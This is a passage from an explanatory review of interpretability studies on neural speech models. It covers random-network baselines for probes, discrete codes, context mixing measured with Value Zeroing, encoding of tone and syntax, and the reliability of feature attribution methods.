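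The content of the pictures remained a confound for global RSA, because captions of similar pictures tend to use similar words. A network that encoded only this content could still appear to encode phonemes. The researchers therefore predicted phoneme similarity from picture similarity, then measured how much adding the network's similarities improved the prediction. Similarities from the top recurrent layers still improved it substantially.

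These findings weaken one inference from the 2017 study. Its probe identified phonemes better from the first two recurrent layers than from the sound input, but an untrained network might have produced much of that improvement. The same doubt applies to studies of speech recognisers by Yonatan Belinkov, James Glass and others, which also reported no scores for untrained networks. The finding that phonemes can be decoded from every layer still holds, because it does not depend on where the information came from. The decline in accuracy above the second layer is probably an effect of training, because in the untrained networks tested in 2020, phonemes became easier to decode towards the top.

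It is less certain where phoneme encoding peaks. Most methods used in 2020 showed this peak in the third and fourth recurrent layers of the picture-matching network, not the first two. The designs and recordings differed, and *Visually grounded models of spoken language* notes that findings have differed across studies about which layers encode phonemes best.

Chrupała and colleagues recommend always running the random baseline, using more than one method, and adding global analyses to local probes. They call the advice tentative. The Transformer and the recurrent networks differed in training data as well as design, and the two global methods tested slightly different things, since RSA takes the order of phonemes into account and the probe considers only their presence.

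### Do discrete codes correspond to phonemes?

Linguists describe speech with a small set of symbols, whereas a network's representations can take endlessly many values. Vector quantization makes the representations more like symbols by adding a layer with a codebook, a list of K learned vectors. The layer replaces each incoming representation with the nearest vector in the codebook, so an utterance becomes a sequence of code numbers from 1 to K. Other researchers had claimed that such codes correspond to phonemes or words. In *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021) tested how far the match with phonemes depended on the network and on the method of measuring it.

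One of their networks matched Flickr8K recordings with pictures and had a codebook after its first, second or third recurrent layer. The other learned to reconstruct sound from about 15 hours of speech by more than 100 people. The researchers varied the codebook from 32 to 1,024 codes, trained each version three times and included untrained versions. They then used four measures:

- **Normalised mutual information** measures how much knowing the code reveals about the phoneme, and the reverse, on a scale from 0 to 1.
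- **A probe** predicts the phoneme from the code.
- **RSA** compares the similarity of whole utterances as code sequences with their similarity as phoneme strings.
- **ABX** is a triple test like the one with syllables in 2017: two recordings of "beg" should have more similar codes than "beg" and "bag".

The first two agreed closely, as theory predicts for discrete codes. For the picture-matching network, both scores were clearly better for codebooks after the first and second layers than after the third, and generally better for larger codebooks. RSA scores were about as high at the third layer as at the second, and at the first layer they were highest for medium-sized codebooks. Higy and colleagues attribute this difference to unrelated information in the codes. A probe can ignore information about the speaker, but in RSA that information makes two recordings of the same words look less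 alike. Results from a separate classifier supported this explanation. They showed that training had strengthened speaker information at the first layer, particularly in large codebooks, and effectively removed it by the third.

ABX differed most from the other measures because of the length of the recordings. When the researchers recalculated RSA on the three-phoneme snippets used for ABX, its correlation with ABX across versions of the picture-matching network was 0.93, compared with 0.16 for whole utterances. With 1,024 codes available, two short snippets often have no codes in common, so nearly all pairs are at the maximum distance. Cutting the snippets out after the network had processed the full utterance did not solve the problem. The sound-reconstructing network was much less affected, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.93, perhaps because its codes depend on only a short stretch of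 sound.

ABX was the standard measure in the ZeroSpeech challenges, but someone choosing a codebook size with it alone could wrongly reject the larger ones. Even the best results matched phonemes only moderately, with RSA correlations of around 0.3 and normalised mutual information slightly above 0.25. The codes carry information about phonemes, but treating each code as a phoneme would be a mistake.

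### Speech to children and speech to adults

While testing its methods, the group also tried to make its training data more like what children hear. Adults speak to young children in short, repetitive sentences with exaggerated intonation. In *Learning to Understand Child-directed and Adult-directed Speech*, Gelderloos, Chrupała and Alishahi (2020) asked whether speaking this way makes speech easier for a network to understand.

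Gelderloos and colleagues used recordings of the same caregivers playing with their children and being interviewed by researchers, with 21,465 segments of each kind. Both kinds averaged about 3.4 seconds, but segments addressed to children contained an average of 4.5 words, compared with 9.5 for those addressed to adults. Few such recordings come with pictures, so they trained networks to match each segment with a numerical summary of its transcript's meaning, produced by a text model. To separate the effects of language from those of acoustics, they also trained networks on synthetic versions of the same transcripts, using the same six voices for child-directed and adult-directed speech.

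The table gives the share of test segments for which the network ranked the correct meaning first.

| Training speech | Tested on speech to children | Tested on speech to adults |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, to children | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Natural, to adults | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Synthetic, to children | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Synthetic, to adults | 0.68 | 0.83 |

The two networks did about equally well on the kind of speech each was trained on, but the one trained on adult-directed speech did better on the other kind. Child-directed speech helped at first. After four passes through the synthetic data, the network trained on child-directed speech scored 0.61 on validation segments, and the other scored 0.53. By the fortieth pass, the network trained on adult-directed speech was ahead, 0.85 to 0.81. Since the pattern also appeared with synthetic voices, at least part of it must come from the words and sentences.

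The model trained on adult-directed speech may have transferred better because its training set contained about twice as many words and a much larger vocabulary, although both sets had the same number of segments. Gelderloos and colleagues add that the text model may represent adult sentences better, and that scores on different test sets are not strictly comparable. Their network also had no way to select its input, whereas infants pay more attention to speech addressed to them. Child-directed speech could therefore help children in a way that this experiment couldn't detect.

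### Learning from Peppa Pig

In *Learning English with Peppa Pig*, Nikolaus, Alishahi and Chrupała (2022) used dialogue from the children's cartoon instead of captions. The characters often talk about absent things, such as a planned visit to friends. The training set contained about ten hours of dialogue, cut into clips averaging 2.3 seconds without regard to sentence boundaries.

The cartoon creates a new risk that the network will match George's voice with pictures of George without using his words. Nikolaus and colleagues therefore tested it on the narrator's comments, which were not in its training data. One actor speaks all of these comments, so the voice doesn't indicate which characters are on screen. The comments also describe the scene more directly than the dialogue does.

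The network placed the correct clip among its top ten out of 100 for 73% of the narrator's comments, where chance is 10%. Given two clips of equal length, it chose the correct one 91% of the time. A stricter test used pairs of phrases that differed in one word, such as "Peppa loves jumping" and "George loves jumping". Each phrase served once as the correct answer and once as the wrong one, so a preference for a frequent character could not raise the score. Accuracy was 80% for nouns and 79% for verbs.

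The verb score is notable because earlier networks trained on still pictures had learned verbs poorly. Motion does not explain the score, since accuracy on verbs hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the order of the video frames. The clips in this test averaged under half a second, or four to five frames, so they contained little movement. Frame order did matter when the network had to match longer clips.

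Words for concrete things that looked similar each time they appeared, such as "ice", "box" and "sand", were among the easiest. "House" was among the hardest, because the cartoon shows houses from inside and outside and characters mention them when none is in view.

The main limit on the experiment's realism is the network's prior training. Its sound component was wav2vec 2.0, trained on recordings of people reading aloud, and its video component had been trained on clips labelled with human actions. With neither kind of prior training, accuracy on single words fell to 56%, barely above chance, and some training runs failed. The experiment therefore shows that dialogue loosely matched to video can teach word meanings to a network already trained on a good deal of speech, but not that ten hours of cartoons are enough for an untrained one. Prior training on sound helped more than prior training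 on video, and the best results required further training of the sound component on the cartoon.

### Who adopted the advice

The clearest outside recognition of the 2020 study is in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in which Belinkov (2021) lists it among four studies that advocate random baselines. The other three are older and concern text. The Tilburg group showed how the baseline behaves for speech, and that this depends on the network's design and the length of sound analysed. Belinkov also cites the 2019 paper as an example of finding linguistic structure without training a probe.

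His review also describes controls for other weaknesses. John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave words random labels and measured how well a probe could learn them. A probe that succeeds is memorising, so its score on the real labels is less trustworthy. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. Abhilasha Ravichander and her co-authors tested whether networks encode only what they use. They trained networks on data in which a property was useless for the task, and probes could still detect that property.

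Later speech studies make similar comparisons, but it is uncertain whether the Tilburg work influenced them. In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023), Martin, Gauthier and colleagues tested whether HuBERT, a self-supervised Transformer, distinguishes English sounds such as the "p" in "peak", the "p" in "speak" and the "b" in "beak". They compared it with a copy that had random weights and a version trained on sounds other than speech. The random copy performed above chance but well below the trained models, especially in its Transformer layers, which fits the 2020 explanation. Martin and colleagues cite Belinkov's review but not the Tilburg paper, so any influence was probably indirect.

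Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, also cite the review but not the 2020 study. They probed HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 repeatedly during training, which shows more detail than comparing the models only before and after it. The score for identifying phonemes was about 0.18 after only 100 updates and eventually rose to 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.83 for wav2vec 2.0. The score for finding the boundaries between phonemes started at 0.65 to 0.68 and rose only to 0.76 and 0.79. Khorrami and Räsänen had already found in 2021 that untrained visually grounded networks detect many phoneme boundaries. A high boundary score is therefore weak evidence of learning compared with a high score for phoneme identity.

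Collaborators of the group have also used the untrained-network baseline, though this is weaker evidence of its wider influence. In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024), Marianne de Heer Kloots and Zuidema trained probes to tell "l" from "r". The probes were right 90 to 99% of the time with trained networks and 62 to 71% with untrained ones.

None of these studies rejects the random baseline, but that baseline cannot show whether a trained network has learned words or only short runs of phonemes, since either could help it identify words better than its untrained copy. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) tests this by removing information about three-phoneme sequences from the representations before probing for words. Accuracy fell substantially in most layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Results were mixed in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers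 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0, where probes still identified words far better than guesses based on word length or three-phoneme sequences. Those layers therefore encode words partly independently of the local sounds.

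## Context mixing, tone and attribution in large speech models, 2022 to 2026

A probe can show that a layer encodes whether a word is singular or plural, but not which part of the recording supplied that information, which in a Transformer could be anywhere in the input. Context mixing is the degree to which the representation of one position draws on other positions. Mohebbi's doctoral work began with a method for measuring context mixing in text models, which he then adapted to speech.

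### Value Zeroing

In each layer, a Transformer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. The match between the query of position i and the key of position j determines the attention weight αᵢⱼ, and the weights for each i sum to 1. The layer multiplies each value by its weight, adds the sum of these to position i's existing representation, rescales the result and passes it through a small network.

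Many researchers have used attention weights to measure context mixing. But a large weight has little effect if the value it multiplies is small, and later steps in the layer can change the result considerably. Earlier studies found that attention often concentrates on uninformative words, and that altering or removing the weights could leave a model's performance unchanged or even improve it.

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, therefore measured each position's effect on the output of the whole layer. Their method, Value Zeroing, sets the value vector of position j to zero, keeps all the queries, keys and attention weights, and recomputes the other positions. The score is the cosine distance between the original output for position i, written xᵢ, and the new one:

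C(i, j) = 1 − cos(xᵢ, xᵢ with vⱼ = 0)

Deleting word j from the input would also change the attention weights, so the score would no longer isolate what j contributed.

In an invented example, a simplified layer processes the words "the dogs bark" and only adds the weighted values to the incoming representation. "Bark" enters the layer as (3, 0) and leaves it as (3, 4).

| Blanked word | Attention weight from "bark" | Value vector | New output for "bark" | Cosine distance |
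|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | (0, 1) | (3, 3.4) | 0.003 |
| dogs | 0.3 | (0, 10) | (3, 1) | 0.178 |
| bark | 0.1 | (0, 4) | (3, 3.6) | 0.001 |

"The" receives twice as much attention as "dogs", but zeroing its value vector hardly changes the direction of the output. Value Zeroing therefore ranks "dogs" as more important, which makes sense because "dogs" determines whether the verb should be "bark" or "barks".

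Mohebbi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing on BERT with sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". They hid "do" and checked whether Value Zeroing and other measures of context mixing picked out "pictures", the only word that rules out "does". Raw attention did worse than random scores. Value Zeroing gave the deciding word more weight than the other measures did, and its scores tended to be higher in layers where a probe could decode grammatical number more easily (a correlation of about 0.65). They also blanked words in the input and recorded how far BERT's confidence in the right answer fell. Value Zeroing matched these falls better than the other measures did, but the correlations were only 0.26 for the original model and 0.31 for a version fine-tuned on the task. It therefore shows how a layer combines words better than it shows what decides the final output.

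The method also led to a disagreement with a group in Japan. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) had compared how much each position takes from its context with how much it keeps of itself. Context accounted for well under half, which suggested that masked language models mostly preserve words rather than mix them. Mohebbi and colleagues reply that what a position keeps already contains context from earlier layers. The reply is sound, but the two methods also measure different things. Mohebbi and colleagues rescale their scores to sum to 1 for each position, so the scores show which words contribute most but not how much mixing a layer does overall.

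### How speech models handle French homophones

Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) applied Value Zeroing to speech in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, which won the Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP 2023. A spoken word in their data covers about 19 positions on average, so they zeroed all the positions of a word together.

The researchers needed recordings in which one known word determines how to spell another. French has many such cases, because words like "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same. In "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), only "les" shows that "livres" needs a final "s". They collected 1,000 such clips from Common Voice, a public collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. In 720 clips a determiner such as "les" determines the spelling of a noun, in 257 a pronoun determines the spelling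 of a verb, and in 23 a determiner and noun together determine the spelling of a verb. All five models in the study transcribed both the cue and the ambiguous word correctly in every clip, and the researchers examined how the models did this.

Two of the models, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1, are encoder-only versions of wav2vec 2.0. They process the sound in a stack of layers and convert the top layer's output directly into text. The other three are different sizes of Whisper, which has an encoder for the sound and a decoder that writes the transcript piece by piece, using both the encoder's output and the text it has already written.

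In XLSR-53, the cue contributed strongly to the ambiguous word in the middle layers, notably layers 10, 12 and 15 of 24. In a copy with random weights, the cue contributed little in any layer. The medium-sized Whisper's encoder barely differed from its random copy, apart from a slight rise in a few of the last layers. Whisper's decoder did use the cue, mainly in the written form it had just produced.

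Probes trained to tell singular from plural supported this account. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of the XLSR models but rose gradually through Whisper's encoder. The probes were almost perfect on Whisper's decoder, but they also did very well on a decoder with random weights, so that result is weak evidence.

The most direct evidence comes from removing the cue. When the researchers silenced it in the recording, the XLSR models became much less confident of the correct spelling, while Whisper's confidence hardly changed. Whisper's confidence fell when they replaced the written cue in its decoder with a placeholder. Whisper therefore works out grammatical agreement mostly from its own transcript, and a study of its encoder alone would miss this. The silencing test does not show that Whisper can do without the audio of "les", because its decoder still had the correct written word.

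The difference may be due to training as well as design. Whisper learned from transcribed speech from the start, whereas the XLSR models first learned from untranscribed recordings. Each clip has only one cue, so the study does not show what these models do when several cues agree or conflict.

### Separating the words from the voice

Representations in speech models also combine what someone said with how they said it. In *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders*, Mohebbi, Chrupała, Ivan Titov and colleagues (2024) separated the two by adding two small networks to an existing model. The text network compresses each representation into a short vector that must suffice for transcription, and a penalty on retained information pushes it to discard everything else. The acoustic network does the same for another task, such as recognising emotion,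 but the classifier for that task also receives the text vector, so the acoustic vector does not need to encode the words. With the large wav2vec 2.0, the separated vectors gave 66% accuracy on four emotions and 99% on identifying 24 speakers, compared with 62% and 98% for the original representations. Probes showed that the separation had largely worked. Across all the models, they identified the speaker from text vectors only 5 to 7% of the time, where chance is 4%, and acoustic vectors were useless for transcription. Both kinds of vector helped to recognise emotion, although the acoustic contribution was much smaller in the last layers of a model fine-tuned for transcription. Mohebbi and colleagues suggest using the method to protect speakers' privacy, but probes still identified the speaker from the acoustic vectors trained for emotion 17 to 52% of the time, so these vectors would hide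 identity only partly.

### Tone in Mandarin and Vietnamese

Some languages use pitch to distinguish words, which is called tone. In Mandarin, the syllable "ma" can be four different words depending on whether its pitch is level, rising, dipping or falling. By one estimate, more than 60% of the world's languages use tone in some way. Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024) asked in *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language* whether speech models encode tone without being explicitly trained to, and whether they do so only after training on a tonal language.

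They compared five models based on wav2vec 2.0, each trained on one language. The English model was trained on 960 hours of speech, the French and Mandarin models on 1,000 hours each, the Cantonese model on 2,800 and the Vietnamese model on 13,000. They then trained probes to identify a syllable's tone from each layer. For Mandarin, they used 223,851 syllables for training and 45,772 for testing, and for Vietnamese, 124,248 and 29,629. No sequence of phonemes appeared in both the training and test sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising which tones go with which syllables.

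On Mandarin, probes on every layer of every model did better than probes given only the pitch curve or standard sound features, which in turn did better than a text model. Even the English and French models therefore encode tone, though they did worse overall than the models trained on tonal languages and lost much of the tone information in their final layers. Training on one tonal language did not always help with another. On Vietnamese, the Cantonese model did slightly better than the English one, but the Mandarin model did about the same as the English one. Shen and colleagues think this is probably because Vietnamese tones also depend on voice quality, such as creakiness, while Mandarin tones depend mainly on pitch.

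Fine-tuning for transcription strengthened the encoding of tone in the Mandarin and Vietnamese models, where tone is needed to choose the right written word, and weakened it in the English model, where it is not.

The comparison with human listeners had mixed results. Children become sensitive to tones earlier than to consonants. Shen and colleagues trained new English and Mandarin models on about 710 hours of speech each and probed them every 5,000 steps, but saw no clear difference between how they learned tones and consonants. The models resembled adults more closely. Non-native listeners often confuse Mandarin's rising tone with its dipping tone, and its level tone with its falling one. The English model fell furthest behind the Mandarin model on these two pairs.

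Shen and colleagues also report human-like results for consonants, but the evidence is weaker. They tested three groups of Mandarin consonants that English speakers tend to hear as one sound. The English model did about as well as the Mandarin model on two of the groups, so it did not show the English speakers' difficulty with them. Differences between the models also weaken the comparison between languages. The Vietnamese model had 13 times as much training data as the Mandarin one, and the Cantonese model had a different, larger design.

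### A speech model trained on Dutch

De Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) later controlled the training more closely in *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* They trained a wav2vec 2.0 model on 831 hours of Dutch and compared it with three models of the same design. One was trained on 960 hours of English, one on 100,000 hours of speech in 23 languages, including 4,500 hours of Dutch, and one only on sounds other than speech. Shen is also an author, but Chrupała is not.

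Probes identified Dutch phonemes best in the Dutch model, and that model's word representations also formed clearer groups. The advantage was much less clear on ABX, the triple test that Higy and colleagues had found sensitive to recording length. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that Dutch-specific information occupies a small part of the representation, which a trained probe can find but ABX largely misses.

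They then fine-tuned all four models on 78 hours of transcribed Dutch. The table gives the percentage of words each model got wrong on three of the five test sets.

| Original training | Audiobooks | Conversation | Telephone speech and news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 15.4 | 65.6 | 25.2 |
| 23 languages | 23.1 | 78.8 | 37.2 |
| English | 32.3 | 84.4 | 53.1 |
| Sounds other than speech | 58.6 | 94.9 | 75.7 |

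The Dutch model did better than the multilingual one despite being trained on less than a fifth as much Dutch. Some of its advantage may come from the type of speech in its training data, which included conversations and recordings from the same collection as the test audiobooks. It still did better on the telephone and news recordings, which came from a separate collection.

### Syntax, and a probe in reverse

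Shen's first study of speech models, *Wave to Syntax* (Shen, Alishahi and colleagues, 2023), found that several models encode the grammatical structure of sentences moderately well, most strongly in their middle layers and generally less well than BERT does. Comparison with a simple count of the words in each sentence suggested that most of this information was tied to word identity.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, returned to the question with a method that reverses the usual probe. Their encoding probe predicts the network's representation from a set of known features: the acoustics, the phonemes, the speaker, the words and the syntax. They then remove one group of features, fit the probe again and measure how much more of the variation in the representation goes unexplained:

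contribution of a feature = unexplained share without it − unexplained share with all features

The encoding probe measures all the contributions on the same scale. In the base wav2vec 2.0, removing phonemes or acoustics worsened its predictions more than removing the speaker did, even though an ordinary probe identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and phonemes with only 70.3%. In a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, the top layers encoded almost only the speaker. An ordinary probe could still detect phonemes there, although they accounted for a negligible part of the representation.

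Removing the syntactic features made the prediction worse in both speech models and BERT, even when the probe still had the word features. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode some syntax beyond the words themselves, which qualifies the 2023 result. However, the syntactic features include a word's position and the length of the sentence, which a model could represent without any grammar. Shen and colleagues also warn that larger and richer groups of features can appear to contribute more. Like other probes, the method cannot show whether the model uses the information.

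### Testing the reliability of feature attribution

Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output. Most evaluations for speech have tested whether these scores are valid, meaning that they identify what determined the output. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether the scores are even reliable, meaning that repeated measurements give similar results.

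The researchers fine-tuned the base wav2vec 2.0 model nine times for each of three tasks, changing only the random seed. The tasks were recognising a speaker's gender, identifying which of 40 people was speaking, and classifying a spoken command by its action, object and location. Since all the versions started from the same model and were nearly always right, the researchers assumed that these versions relied on similar parts of each recording. A reliable attribution method should then highlight similar parts across versions.

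They tested four common methods. Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input value. Integrated Gradients adds up this sensitivity along a path from silence to the recording. Feature Ablation silences one stretch of sound at a time and records how the output changes. LIME silences many combinations of stretches and fits a simple model to the results.

To compare two versions of the model, the researchers took the 20% of the input with the highest scores in each and calculated how much of it was the same:

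agreement = (parts in both top 20% sets) / (parts in one top 20% set)

If a recording has 100 parts and the two sets of 20 have 12 in common, agreement is 12/20 = 0.6. Random scores would give about 0.2. The researchers averaged agreement over all the recordings for each of the 36 pairs of versions.

When the methods scored the sound at fine time resolution, agreement was mostly below 0.6. LIME was usually barely better than chance. Integrated Gradients was generally the most reliable, but its agreement did not exceed 0.5 on most tasks. Its best result, a median of about 0.7 on gender with wide variation between pairs, came when the researchers attributed the output to the model's first-stage features instead of the raw sound. Combining the fine-grained scores into one score per word did not help, even for spoken commands.

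Silencing whole words from the start worked much better, but only for the commands. The table also gives the models' accuracy and the nine versions' agreement on recordings that at least one of them got wrong (0 is chance, 1 is complete agreement).

| Task | Accuracy | Agreement on errors | Attribution when whole words are silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.999 | 0.356 | Not consistently reliable |
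| Speaker | 0.990 | 0.677 | Not consistently reliable |
| Command: action | 0.997 | 0.520 | Much more reliable |
| Command: object | 0.999 | 0.602 | Much more reliable |
| Command: location | 0.999 | 0.591 | More reliable, but less so than action and object |

This is probably because a command depends on one or two words, so silencing them changes the output in every version. The clues to a speaker's gender or identity are spread over the whole recording, and each version can rely on different ones.

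That explanation also weakens the test, because if two versions rely on different clues, their attributions ought to differ, and low agreement doesn't mean the method is at fault. The versions' moderate agreement on errors makes it more plausible that they rely on different clues, although errors were rare. The results for commands are less open to this objection, because the same models gave much more consistent scores when the researchers silenced whole words. High agreement would not prove validity either, since a method that always highlighted the first word would agree with itself perfectly. The study gives users good reason to distrust a fine-grained map of which milliseconds mattered, at least until someone has repeated the analysis on a second version of the model.

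### The tutorial and the use of these methods

Chrupała, Mohebbi and Shen taught these methods at Interspeech, a leading speech research conference, in Rotterdam on 17 August 2025. According to InDeep's programme, Chrupała opened the three-hour tutorial by explaining why speech is hard to interpret. Martijn Bentum of Radboud University covered probes and comparisons of representations, Mohebbi covered context mixing and the limits of raw attention, and Shen covered feature attribution. Participants could work through the methods in code notebooks, which remain online.

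The eight organisers also published a reading list of recent studies that analyse speech models. InDeep's page for the list invites additions and announces a survey by the same team. The tutorial and list make the methods easier to adopt, but they are the group's own efforts to spread its work, so they are not evidence that other researchers use the methods.

Two 2024 studies with InDeep authors build on this work. In one, *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Hamidreza Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi used Value Zeroing to trace which words text models rely on when a sentence contains several grammatical cues.

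The other study, *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024), is more critical. In another criticism from inside the consortium, Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues point out that findings such as Shen's on syntax are mostly correlations, with no direct link to what a model does when it transcribes speech.

Pouw and colleagues studied a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned for transcription, whose output can be checked. English speakers often pronounce "clean pan" as "cleam pan", because the "n" adapts to the "p" that follows, and listeners still hear "clean". The model also restored the intended consonant more often before "pan" than before "spoon", where the change would not occur naturally. It still did so in 40% of the unnatural cases, possibly because it had learned which words exist. Probes showed that in the final layers the representation shifted from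 the spoken sound to the intended one. Interventions on the model suggested that it needs very little of the surrounding sound to make this correction.
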